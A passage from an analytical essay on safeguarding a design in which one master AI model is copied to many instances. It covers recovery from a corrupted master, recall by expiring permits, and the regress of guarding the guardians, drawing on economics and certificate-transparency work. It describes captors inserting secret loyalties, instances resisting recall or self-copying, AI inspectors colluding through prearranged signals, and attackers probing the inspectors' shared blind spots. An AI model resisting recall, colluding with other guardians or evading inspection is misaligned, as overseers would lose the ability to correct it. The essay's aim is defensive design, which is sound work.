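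The companies can change their published commitments in the same way. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The company did this openly, and nobody has shown that it was part of a plan to seize power. But the change shows that companies can remove their own voluntary rules when competition makes those rules harder to keep.

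Forethought wants security that holds up even against senior executives. It concedes that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power, but still expects safeguards to reduce the risk substantially. Leaders can't remove government oversight on their own, and some may only consider taking power if they see a clear opportunity, which safeguards could deny them. Forethought also recommends training the AI systems that do research to refuse requests to insert secret loyalties. In a germline design, this refusal would have to come from the master itself, so it would fail if the master were already corrupt.

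Key holders outside the company would help if the company couldn't dismiss them. The internet's key officers come close to this, since they work for other organisations. It would also help if any change to the holders, the threshold or the root keys took effect only 30 days after public notice. A leader would then have to act in the open for a month, much as a false root key would have to remain visible before resolvers trusted it.

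A government is harder still to guard against. Both sites that hold the internet's root key are in the United States, so one government has legal power over the buildings, whatever the officers' nationalities. Placing holders and backups in several countries would make it harder for any one government to compel a quorum, but it would also give each of them some ability to obstruct an urgent replacement.

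### What recovery requires

People can recover from a bad master if a clean earlier version survives, someone outside the corrupted system can tell that the master is bad, someone outside can overrule the authority that issued it, and the instances accept recall. If each condition independently had a 90 per cent chance of holding, all four would hold only about 66 per cent of the time. Someone who had seized control of the system would probably attack all four together, which would make recovery less likely still.

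A bad master can be replaced with a clean earlier one. OpenAI could withdraw its flattering update quickly because it had saved an earlier version. But a latent fault may have been present for many versions, and an authority that kept only the last ten masters might then have no clean one to restore. Storage costs little compared with training, so it makes sense to keep every master, in places where the present authority can't overwrite them. More copies give thieves more to steal, so the operators can encrypt the copies and split the decryption key, as IANA does with its backups.

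If every saved master is suspect, people can still train a new one from scratch on data they trust, as long as they have the computers, the expertise and a record of which data is safe. This would be slow and expensive, and the new master might be much less capable.

Replacing a bad master requires someone outside the corrupt system who can tell that the master is bad. Their evidence must not have passed through that system, unlike DigiNotar's logs. It could come from old audit results, independent records of the training data, or an earlier master used as an inspector. Without such evidence, people may not agree that there is anything to recover from, and whoever has captured the master can present each warning as a false alarm.

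Replacing a bad master may require someone outside the signing authority who can overrule it. When the certificate company DigiNotar failed, browser makers could remove it from their lists of trusted companies without its consent, because they controlled the software that checked its signatures. Much of today's AI has no such separation. A company that runs its instances on its own servers controls both the signing key and the machines that check the signature, so it can switch the check off. For an outsider to overrule the company, other people would need to control some part of the machinery, such as the data centre or the permits that the chips require before running a model.

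Operators need to know where every instance runs, and they need machines that will stop running a master when it is recalled. A corrupt master might produce instances that resist replacement or copy themselves to other machines first, so recall shouldn't depend on the instance's cooperation. Expiring permits to run the master are probably the best protection. If each permit lasted 21 days, like the signatures on the internet's root keys, all authorised machines would stop running the bad master within 21 days of the last renewal. An attacker who held the permit key could keep renewing the permits, so other people should hold the root keys that can cancel it.

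Even willing operators may hesitate to recall a master that runs hospitals, payments and power grids. A society could keep an older master running a small part of each essential service, so that people know it still works and can expand its role in an emergency. Without that fallback, a recall may be technically possible but more disruptive than anyone in charge will accept.

Corruption would become permanent if these protections failed in ways that reinforced one another. A captor with enough time could destroy or replace the old masters, leave only instances of the corrupt master to investigate complaints, and take over the machines that check signatures. People who discovered the corruption after that would have no clean version to install and no way to make the machines accept one. To make the corruption permanent, the captor would also have to keep rival developers from building a sound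 system, or keep that system from gaining influence over the machines that mattered.

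## Does guarding the guardians bring the problem back?

Guarding the guardians brings part of the problem back. Every person, institution or AI that protects the master could also let a corrupt version through, so each guardian seems to need another. No known answer removes this regress completely, but several shorten it enough that ordinary institutions might manage it. The best protection against one captured guardian is several independent ones, but this could bring back some of the rivalry that a germline design is supposed to end.

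### Why the chain of guardians never ends

The guardian regress follows from three premises:

1. Anyone who can corrupt the master needs a guardian.
2. Every guardian can corrupt the master, if only by letting a corrupt version pass.
3. No guardian may be guarded by itself or by anyone it guards, directly or through others.

No finite group of guardians can satisfy all three. Suppose there are five, and we list one of them, then its guardian, then that guardian's guardian, until the list has six entries. At least one guardian must appear twice, which means it is guarding itself through the others. The list can avoid repeats only if it never ends or if it stops at a guardian whom nobody guards.

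The economist Leonid Hurwicz's Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007), traces the question to the Roman poet Juvenal, who asked who would guard the men that a husband set to watch his wife. A character in Plato's *Republic* had thought it absurd that a guardian should need a guard. Hurwicz wrote about laws and officials, and the later economic research on the question isn't about AI masters either, so applying any of this work to them is an inference.

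A germline design makes the guarding much easier. If AI instances instead copied themselves and passed on their changes, they would have to police each other, because nobody else would be numerous enough. If a million instances need supervision and each supervisor can watch ten, the first level takes 100,000 supervisors, who need 10,000 supervisors of their own, and so on up to a single unwatched supervisor at the sixth level, for a total of 111,111. The supervisors could evolve too. A habit of overlooking misconduct by close relatives might spread, because the relatives would often have the same habit.

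In a germline design, a few guardians can concentrate on the master, the signing key and the minting decision. This makes the regress much shorter, but each guardian matters more.

### A checker small enough to check fully

The chain can stop at something that cannot corrupt the master. Hurwicz's examples are physical and don't depend on a guard who might take a bribe. Spikes at the exit of a car park slash the tyres of anyone who drives out the wrong way, and some tribes in what is now Washington state punished people by leaving them on an island too far from shore to swim back.

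The closest equivalent in software is a program short enough for people to prove it correct. In 2009 a team in Australia completed such a proof for seL4, an operating system core of about 9,000 lines of code. The proof was some 200,000 lines long, too long to check reliably by eye, so the team used another program to check it. Only a fairly small part of that program has to be right for the result to hold. In this way people can keep replacing trust in a large system with trust in a smaller one, until they reach something that several experts can read in full. The original proof still assumed that the compiler and the hardware worked correctly, and Thompson's attack exploits that kind of assumption.

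The machines that run instances could use a program of this kind to check signatures and to reject expired permits or changes of key holders made without the required notice. These are narrow questions with exact answers, but nobody has defined mathematically what it means for a model to have no secret loyalty. A small checker can therefore end the regress for signing and copying, though somebody still has to judge whether a set of weights is fit to be the master.

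### Guardians in a circle

A circle of guardians avoids the regress by having the guardians watch each other. In Hurwicz's version, guard 1 watches both the treasure and guard 3, guard 2 watches guard 1, and guard 3 watches guard 2. Every guard is then watched, so three are enough. Hurwicz says that the circle works if watching a guard makes that guard honest, but he doesn't explain why any of them would bother to watch.

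*Peer discipline and incentives within groups* (Levine and Modica, 2016) describes a way to give auditors a reason to do their job. The members of a group first do something together, such as contributing to a common project. Then, arranged in a ring, each member audits the neighbour on one side. In the first round, the auditor checks whether the neighbour contributed. In later rounds, the auditor checks whether the neighbour carried out the previous audit, and punishes any apparent neglect. After every round, chance determines whether there will be another, so no member can be sure that skipping an audit is safe.

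Let *c* be the cost of carrying out an audit, *P* the punishment for neglect, and *d* the increase in a member's chance of punishment from skipping an audit, if another round follows. Auditing is worthwhile if the probability of another round is at least

*c* / (*d* × *P*)

For example, if an audit costs 20, the punishment is 100 and skipping the audit raises the chance of punishment by 50 percentage points, another round must follow with a probability of at least 40 per cent. At 40 per cent, auditing lasts 1/(1 − 0.4), or about 1.7, rounds on average once it begins. The regress has no fixed last round, but it usually ends within two rounds. If an audit cost 50 or more, no probability below 1 would be high enough, and the scheme would fail.

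Guardians of an AI master might not meet these conditions. In the sandbagging experiment, auditors misjudged most of the models even after long audits, so a careless audit and a careful one can end in the same report. That makes *c* large and *d* small. It is also unclear what would count as a punishment for an AI guardian.

Renegotiating must also be difficult for the members. Once the common project is over, the audits are only extra work for them, so they would all gain by agreeing to cancel them. If everyone expects that, nobody has a reason to contribute. Levine and Modica give the extreme example of members who smash their phones with a hammer after the first meeting. AI guardians on the same network could renegotiate in seconds, and instances of one master might even reach the same decision without communicating.

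A more basic difficulty is that the ring enforces whatever its members have agreed to. Levine and Modica describe their group as collusive, and their examples include criminal gangs. If the guardians agreed to hide a fault in the master, they could use the same audits and punishments against a member who wanted to reveal it.

Mutual guarding exists among people. *Who guards the guardians?*, a network study of an American corporate law firm, describes formally equal partners who developed informal ways to watch and correct one another. Status partly determined which partner would pressure a colleague. This suggests that a group of equals may come to depend on a few influential members, who would be the obvious targets for anyone trying to capture the group.

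### Testing a guardian with known answers

People can also test a guardian with cases whose answers they already know. In *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?*, Rahman (2010) describes Ann, a restaurant owner who hires Bob to compare the till with the bills every night. Ann is too busy to check his work. If she pays him a bonus for finding a discrepancy, he can report one without counting. If she pays him the same whatever he reports, he has no reason to lie but no reason to count either.

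In Rahman's solution, Ann sometimes secretly takes money from the till. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a discrepancy, and on other nights only if he doesn't. Bob has to count the money to know which report will earn his wage.

Suppose that Ann takes money one night in ten and that Bob would need $1 to make up for the effort of counting. Under a formula Rahman derives for a similar case, she would pay him $10 for a correct report of a discrepancy and about $1.11 for a correct report of none. Bob would then earn an average of $2 a night by counting, or $1 after subtracting his effort, which is the same as he would earn by always giving the same report without counting. Raising both payments slightly would make counting the better choice. Rarer tests require a larger reward, so if Ann took money only one night in a thousand, she would have to pay $1,000 for a correct report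 of a discrepancy.

Organisations already use such tests. Rahman mentions that images of bombs appear on American airport inspectors' screens, and that police investigators drop wallets of marked money near officers to see whether they hand them in. Apollo Research similarly planted flaws for AI monitors to find.

Rahman argues that these tests stop the regress, so nobody has to hire another monitor. If a monitor's negligence changes its reports in some situation that the employer can arrange, a test can expose it. If the negligence doesn't change the reports in any situation, they are as informative as honest ones, and the negligence does no harm.

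The argument is weaker when the inspector of an AI master has been captured, because the inspector might report every planted fault and stay silent only about the captor's. To expose this, the authority would have to plant the same fault as the captor, which it can't do without knowing what that fault is. Planted faults can therefore catch lazy inspectors much more easily than disloyal ones.

Ann's way of paying would also discourage Bob from reporting real thefts, because he would lose his wage if he reported a waiter stealing on a night when Ann took nothing. An authority that paid inspectors this way would reward them for finding nothing wrong with a master it wrongly believed to be sound. It could instead pay a flat fee for inspecting real candidates and a bonus for identifying the specific faults it had planted in test models. If the inspectors couldn't tell the test models from the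 real candidates, they would have to examine all of them carefully.

Somebody must also set the tests honestly. Levine and Modica point out that Rahman's employer has unlimited power to make binding commitments. In a germline design, the minting authority would have the employer's role, and a captor who controlled it could stop the tests or give the inspectors the answers. Rahman describes a version in which all payments pass between the monitor and the workers, so the employer gains nothing by cheating. But this would not restrain an authority that stood to gain from the corrupt master itself.

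### Bribes between neighbours

A monitor who finds wrongdoing can report it or take a bribe from the wrongdoer to keep quiet. In *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, Strulovici (2021) thinks Hurwicz's circle seems vulnerable to such collusion, partly because each guard has some indirect control over its own guard. For example, if guard 2 reported guard 1, guard 1 could put pressure on guard 3, who watches guard 2. Such retaliation is a familiar obstacle to whistle-blowing, which Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014) study in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing*.

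In Strulovici's proof, each monitor in a chain investigates the one before. A guilty monitor would pay any bribe smaller than the expected penalty, so the reward for reporting has to be at least as large as that penalty. But a large reward tempts monitors to invent accusations. Because some false accusers escape punishment, the penalty for a false accusation has to be larger than the reward. A monitor facing this larger penalty would pay a larger bribe, so the reward at the next level has to be larger again.

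If 80 per cent of false accusers are punished, the penalty must be at least 1.25 times the reward, and the reward at the next level must be at least that large too. After ten levels the reward has grown more than ninefold, and after twenty it has grown about 87-fold. Any fixed budget eventually runs out, and honest investigation then stops. The monitor one level below no longer risks punishment, so it stops being honest too, and the same happens at each level down to the first.

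The theorem assumes that investigations sometimes fail, that neighbours can bribe one another, and that no monitor has ethical motives. It does not prove that a circle of monitors must fail, though neighbours in a circle could also bribe one another. Strulovici adds that putting two or more monitors at each level might make collusion harder, but they would then have to agree on their findings.

Strulovici concludes that institutions depend on some people behaving ethically. Hurwicz had reached a milder version of this conclusion. He used the word "intervenors" for people who won't act corruptly themselves and have enough power or standing to restrain others, and he thought such people exist but are rare. If he is right, not everyone who can corrupt the master needs a guardian. *The whip and the Bible* (2021) combines both approaches. It takes Levine and Modica's model of monitoring and adds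 members who feel bad about neglecting their duty.

Ordinary ambition can help too. Hurwicz describes an agency whose members took bribes and passed a share to their supervisors, who passed a share to theirs. The corruption stopped at senior judicial officials, who gained more by exposing it. They ran a sting operation that led to arrests and advanced their careers. Hurwicz doesn't claim that this always happens, and gives Prohibition in the United States as a possible case of a rule that nobody could enforce.

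An AI guardian with an intervenor's character would be very valuable, but an authority could not safely assume that an instance of the suspect master had that character. Human guardians may have it, but a captor who can appoint them will try to choose people who don't.

### Letting anyone check

Hurwicz suggests putting voters above all other guardians. Officials enforce the law on citizens, and citizens can remove officials who enforce it corruptly. This is another circle of guardians, but it has too many members for anyone to bribe them all. Voters need evidence, though, which a public log could provide.

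Web certificates already have such logs. After the DigiNotar break-in, engineers at Google developed Certificate Transparency, in which certificate authorities submit their certificates to public logs. Chrome now rejects a certificate unless it comes with evidence that logs have accepted it. A website's owner can search the logs for certificates that nobody at the site requested.

A log of this kind arranges hashes in a tree. It hashes each entry, then each pair of hashes, and continues until one hash remains at the top. Altering any old entry changes the top hash, so anyone who saved an earlier top hash can detect the alteration. The operator can show that an entry is among a million by supplying only about 20 hashes.

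The operators of a germline design could log the hash of every master, along with its test reports and any change of key holders. If machines rejected masters that were not in the log, a captor would find it much harder to secretly give one customer a special version. Readers of the log can notice a problem and warn people, but they can't change the master. The worst they can usually do is raise a false alarm, so they need much less guarding themselves.

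The log proves only that the authority approved a file. Outsiders usually can't inspect the file, because companies keep their weights secret for fear of theft. The log's operator could also show different people different versions, so they have to compare the top hashes they receive.

Even if anyone can check a log, it may go unchecked. If 1,000 people each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of examining an entry carefully, there is a 37 per cent chance that none of them will. The bad releases of XZ Utils were public for weeks before Freund noticed the delay. It would be safer to pay several outside groups to check every entry, while keeping the log open to everyone.

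### Guardians of different lineages

Under joint guarding, any guardian could be corrupt, but none can corrupt the master alone. Shulman designed an arrangement of this kind for two rival states, each staffed by copies of its own emulations. The states want a treaty to restrict dangerous technology, but neither trusts the other to keep it, so they form inspection teams with copies from every lineage that has joined the treaty.

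Each team would run inside a program that protects its members from tampering and whose source code everyone could read. Every member could examine the incoming sensor data and would have an independent way to alert the outside world. Their other messages would have to be short and public, to prevent hidden codes. The states could regularly reset the team to an earlier saved version, so that it would not carry military secrets home.

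A similar team could inspect a candidate for the master. It might include an instance of the present master, an instance of a much older one and a model from another developer, each able to raise an alarm. Shulman's restrictions on messages would limit collusion but probably not end it, because even a short public message can contain a prearranged signal. Regular resets would make it harder for the guardians to trade favours over time, but also harder to run a circle like Levine and Modica's, in which a guardian has to know whether its neighbour did its duty in the previous round.

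*AGI and Lock-in* proposes using several interpreters of an institution's goals for a similar purpose. They would settle their disagreements before the rest of the institution relied on the result. The paper also considers what happens if the information that changed a system also changes the AIs testing it. A few unaffected testers could raise the alarm, and the institution could then return both the system and the testers to an earlier state.

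This works only if some testers remain unaffected, which is more likely if they come from separate lineages than if they are all copies of one master.

### When another layer helps

Extra guardians help a great deal if they fail independently. Suppose that each of five layers of inspection misses 10 per cent of faults. The chance that all five miss the same fault is

0.1⁵ = 0.00001

or 1 in 100,000. But if 5 per cent of each layer's misses are faults that every layer would miss, 0.5 per cent of all faults, or 1 in 200, will get through however many layers there are. With *n* layers, the earlier formula for inspectors with a shared blind spot gives the chance of missing a fault as

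0.005 + 0.995 × 0.0955^*n*

where 0.0955 is the chance that a layer misses a fault outside the shared blind spot, so that each layer still misses 10 per cent overall. Reliability engineers call the shared part of the failures the beta factor. The 5 per cent used here is illustrative, since nobody has measured the figure for inspectors of AI models.

| Number of layers | Faults missed if layers are independent | Faults missed if 5% of misses are shared |
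|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 71 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 170 |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 200 |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 200 |

The second and third layers are worth having even with a shared blind spot, but later ones add almost nothing. After the third layer, making the layers less alike helps more than adding new ones. With three layers, reducing the shared part from 5 per cent of misses to 1 per cent lowers the overall miss rate from 1 in 170 to about 1 in 500. Adding a hundred more layers instead would lower it only to 1 in 200.

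These figures apply to faults that arise by accident. An attacker can look for faults in the shared blind spot. Suppose the attacker has copies of all five inspectors and privately tries 200 faults on them. If each fault has a separate 1 in 200 chance of passing, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one will pass. With fully independent layers, the chance would be 0.2 per cent. The authority can make this search harder by keeping some inspectors secret.

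Extra layers also have drawbacks. If each of five inspectors wrongly rejects 10 per cent of sound masters, and any one of them can block a release, 41 per cent of sound masters will be rejected. Operators would soon want to overrule the inspectors. And if inspectors need access that would let them alter the master, each new one gives an attacker another possible target. If each of five such inspectors has a 1 per cent chance of being captured, the chance that an attacker captures at least one is nearly 5 per cent. New inspectors should therefore be able to read the master and raise objections, but not change it.

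### One guardian or several

If the authority is a single guardian, it is again a single point of failure. A thousand copies of that guardian don't help if the fault is in the master they were copied from, because every copy shares it. Several independent guardians reduce this danger, but they can become rivals, bargain over their approval, or collude.

If the developers of the guardian models also wanted to supply the next master, each would have a reason to reject the others' candidates. A guardian whose approval was essential could withhold it until it received something in return, such as a larger role for its own lineage. Guardians that gained more by cooperating could approve a bad master together and share the benefits.

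Captured guardians can abuse a vote by approving a bad master or by blocking a good one, and no voting rule prevents both. If *k* of *n* guardians must approve a master, the first abuse takes *k* captured guardians and the second takes *n* − *k* + 1. These two numbers add up to *n* + 1, so any rule that makes one abuse harder makes the other easier. If three guardians must agree unanimously, for instance, an attacker must capture all three to approve a bad master but only one to block every replacement for it.

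The two proposals for joint guarding show how hard it is to stay between the extremes. Shulman starts with many rival lineages, and expects extending the joint inspection teams could unite them under a "singleton", a single authority coordinating the whole world. *AGI and Lock-in* starts with one central interpreter and divides it into several. It had favoured centralisation partly because separate parts of an institution might develop slightly different values, and the resulting conflict could do more harm than the original disagreement.

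No experiments appear to have tested whether competition among guardians amounts to the evolution that the design removed, so the answer has to be inferred. The argument that it does relies on Lewontin's three conditions: guardians of different lineages vary, people will keep some and discard others, and new versions of the survivors will inherit many of their traits. Suppose that an authority uses five inspectors of separate origin. Each year it drops the one that delays releases most and replaces it with another copy of the one that delays them least. After four years, all five are copies of the most permissive inspector. Although no inspector copied itself, the authority has selected for leniency and lost the independence it sought by using separate origins.

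One reason to doubt that the problem comes back is that guardians are few and need not reproduce. In a population of self-copying instances, useful variants can arise among millions of individuals and multiply within hours. Five guardians that people replace once a year offer far less variation and far fewer generations, and people can study each one. If the rules give each lineage exactly one place whatever its record, all lineages leave the same number of successors. The covariance term in the Price equation, the formula for selection that Cadotte applies to AI systems, is then zero, as it is for ordinary instances. Guardians could still collude, but this would not automatically make later guardians more inclined to collude. Some rivalry between guardians would even be useful, since rivals have a reason to expose each other's faults.

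The case that guarding the guardians does not bring the problem back seems stronger, provided that people control how many guardians there are and who succeeds them. Several independent guardians would then pose a political problem like those that courts, auditors and treaty inspectors already face, which is serious but develops more slowly than evolution among millions of copies. The arrangement is weakest when guardians are replaced. Giving every lineage a fixed place prevents selection between lineages, but it also protects a guardian that does its job badly. If the authority can remove guardians, it may call the strict ones incompetent and keep the lenient ones.

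One partial remedy is to give the power to replace guardians to an outside body that has no interest in releasing new masters quickly. This body could remove a guardian for failing tests with planted faults, but not for causing delays, and would have to choose the replacement from a lineage not already represented. Its members would be guardians too, so somebody would have to watch how they used this power.
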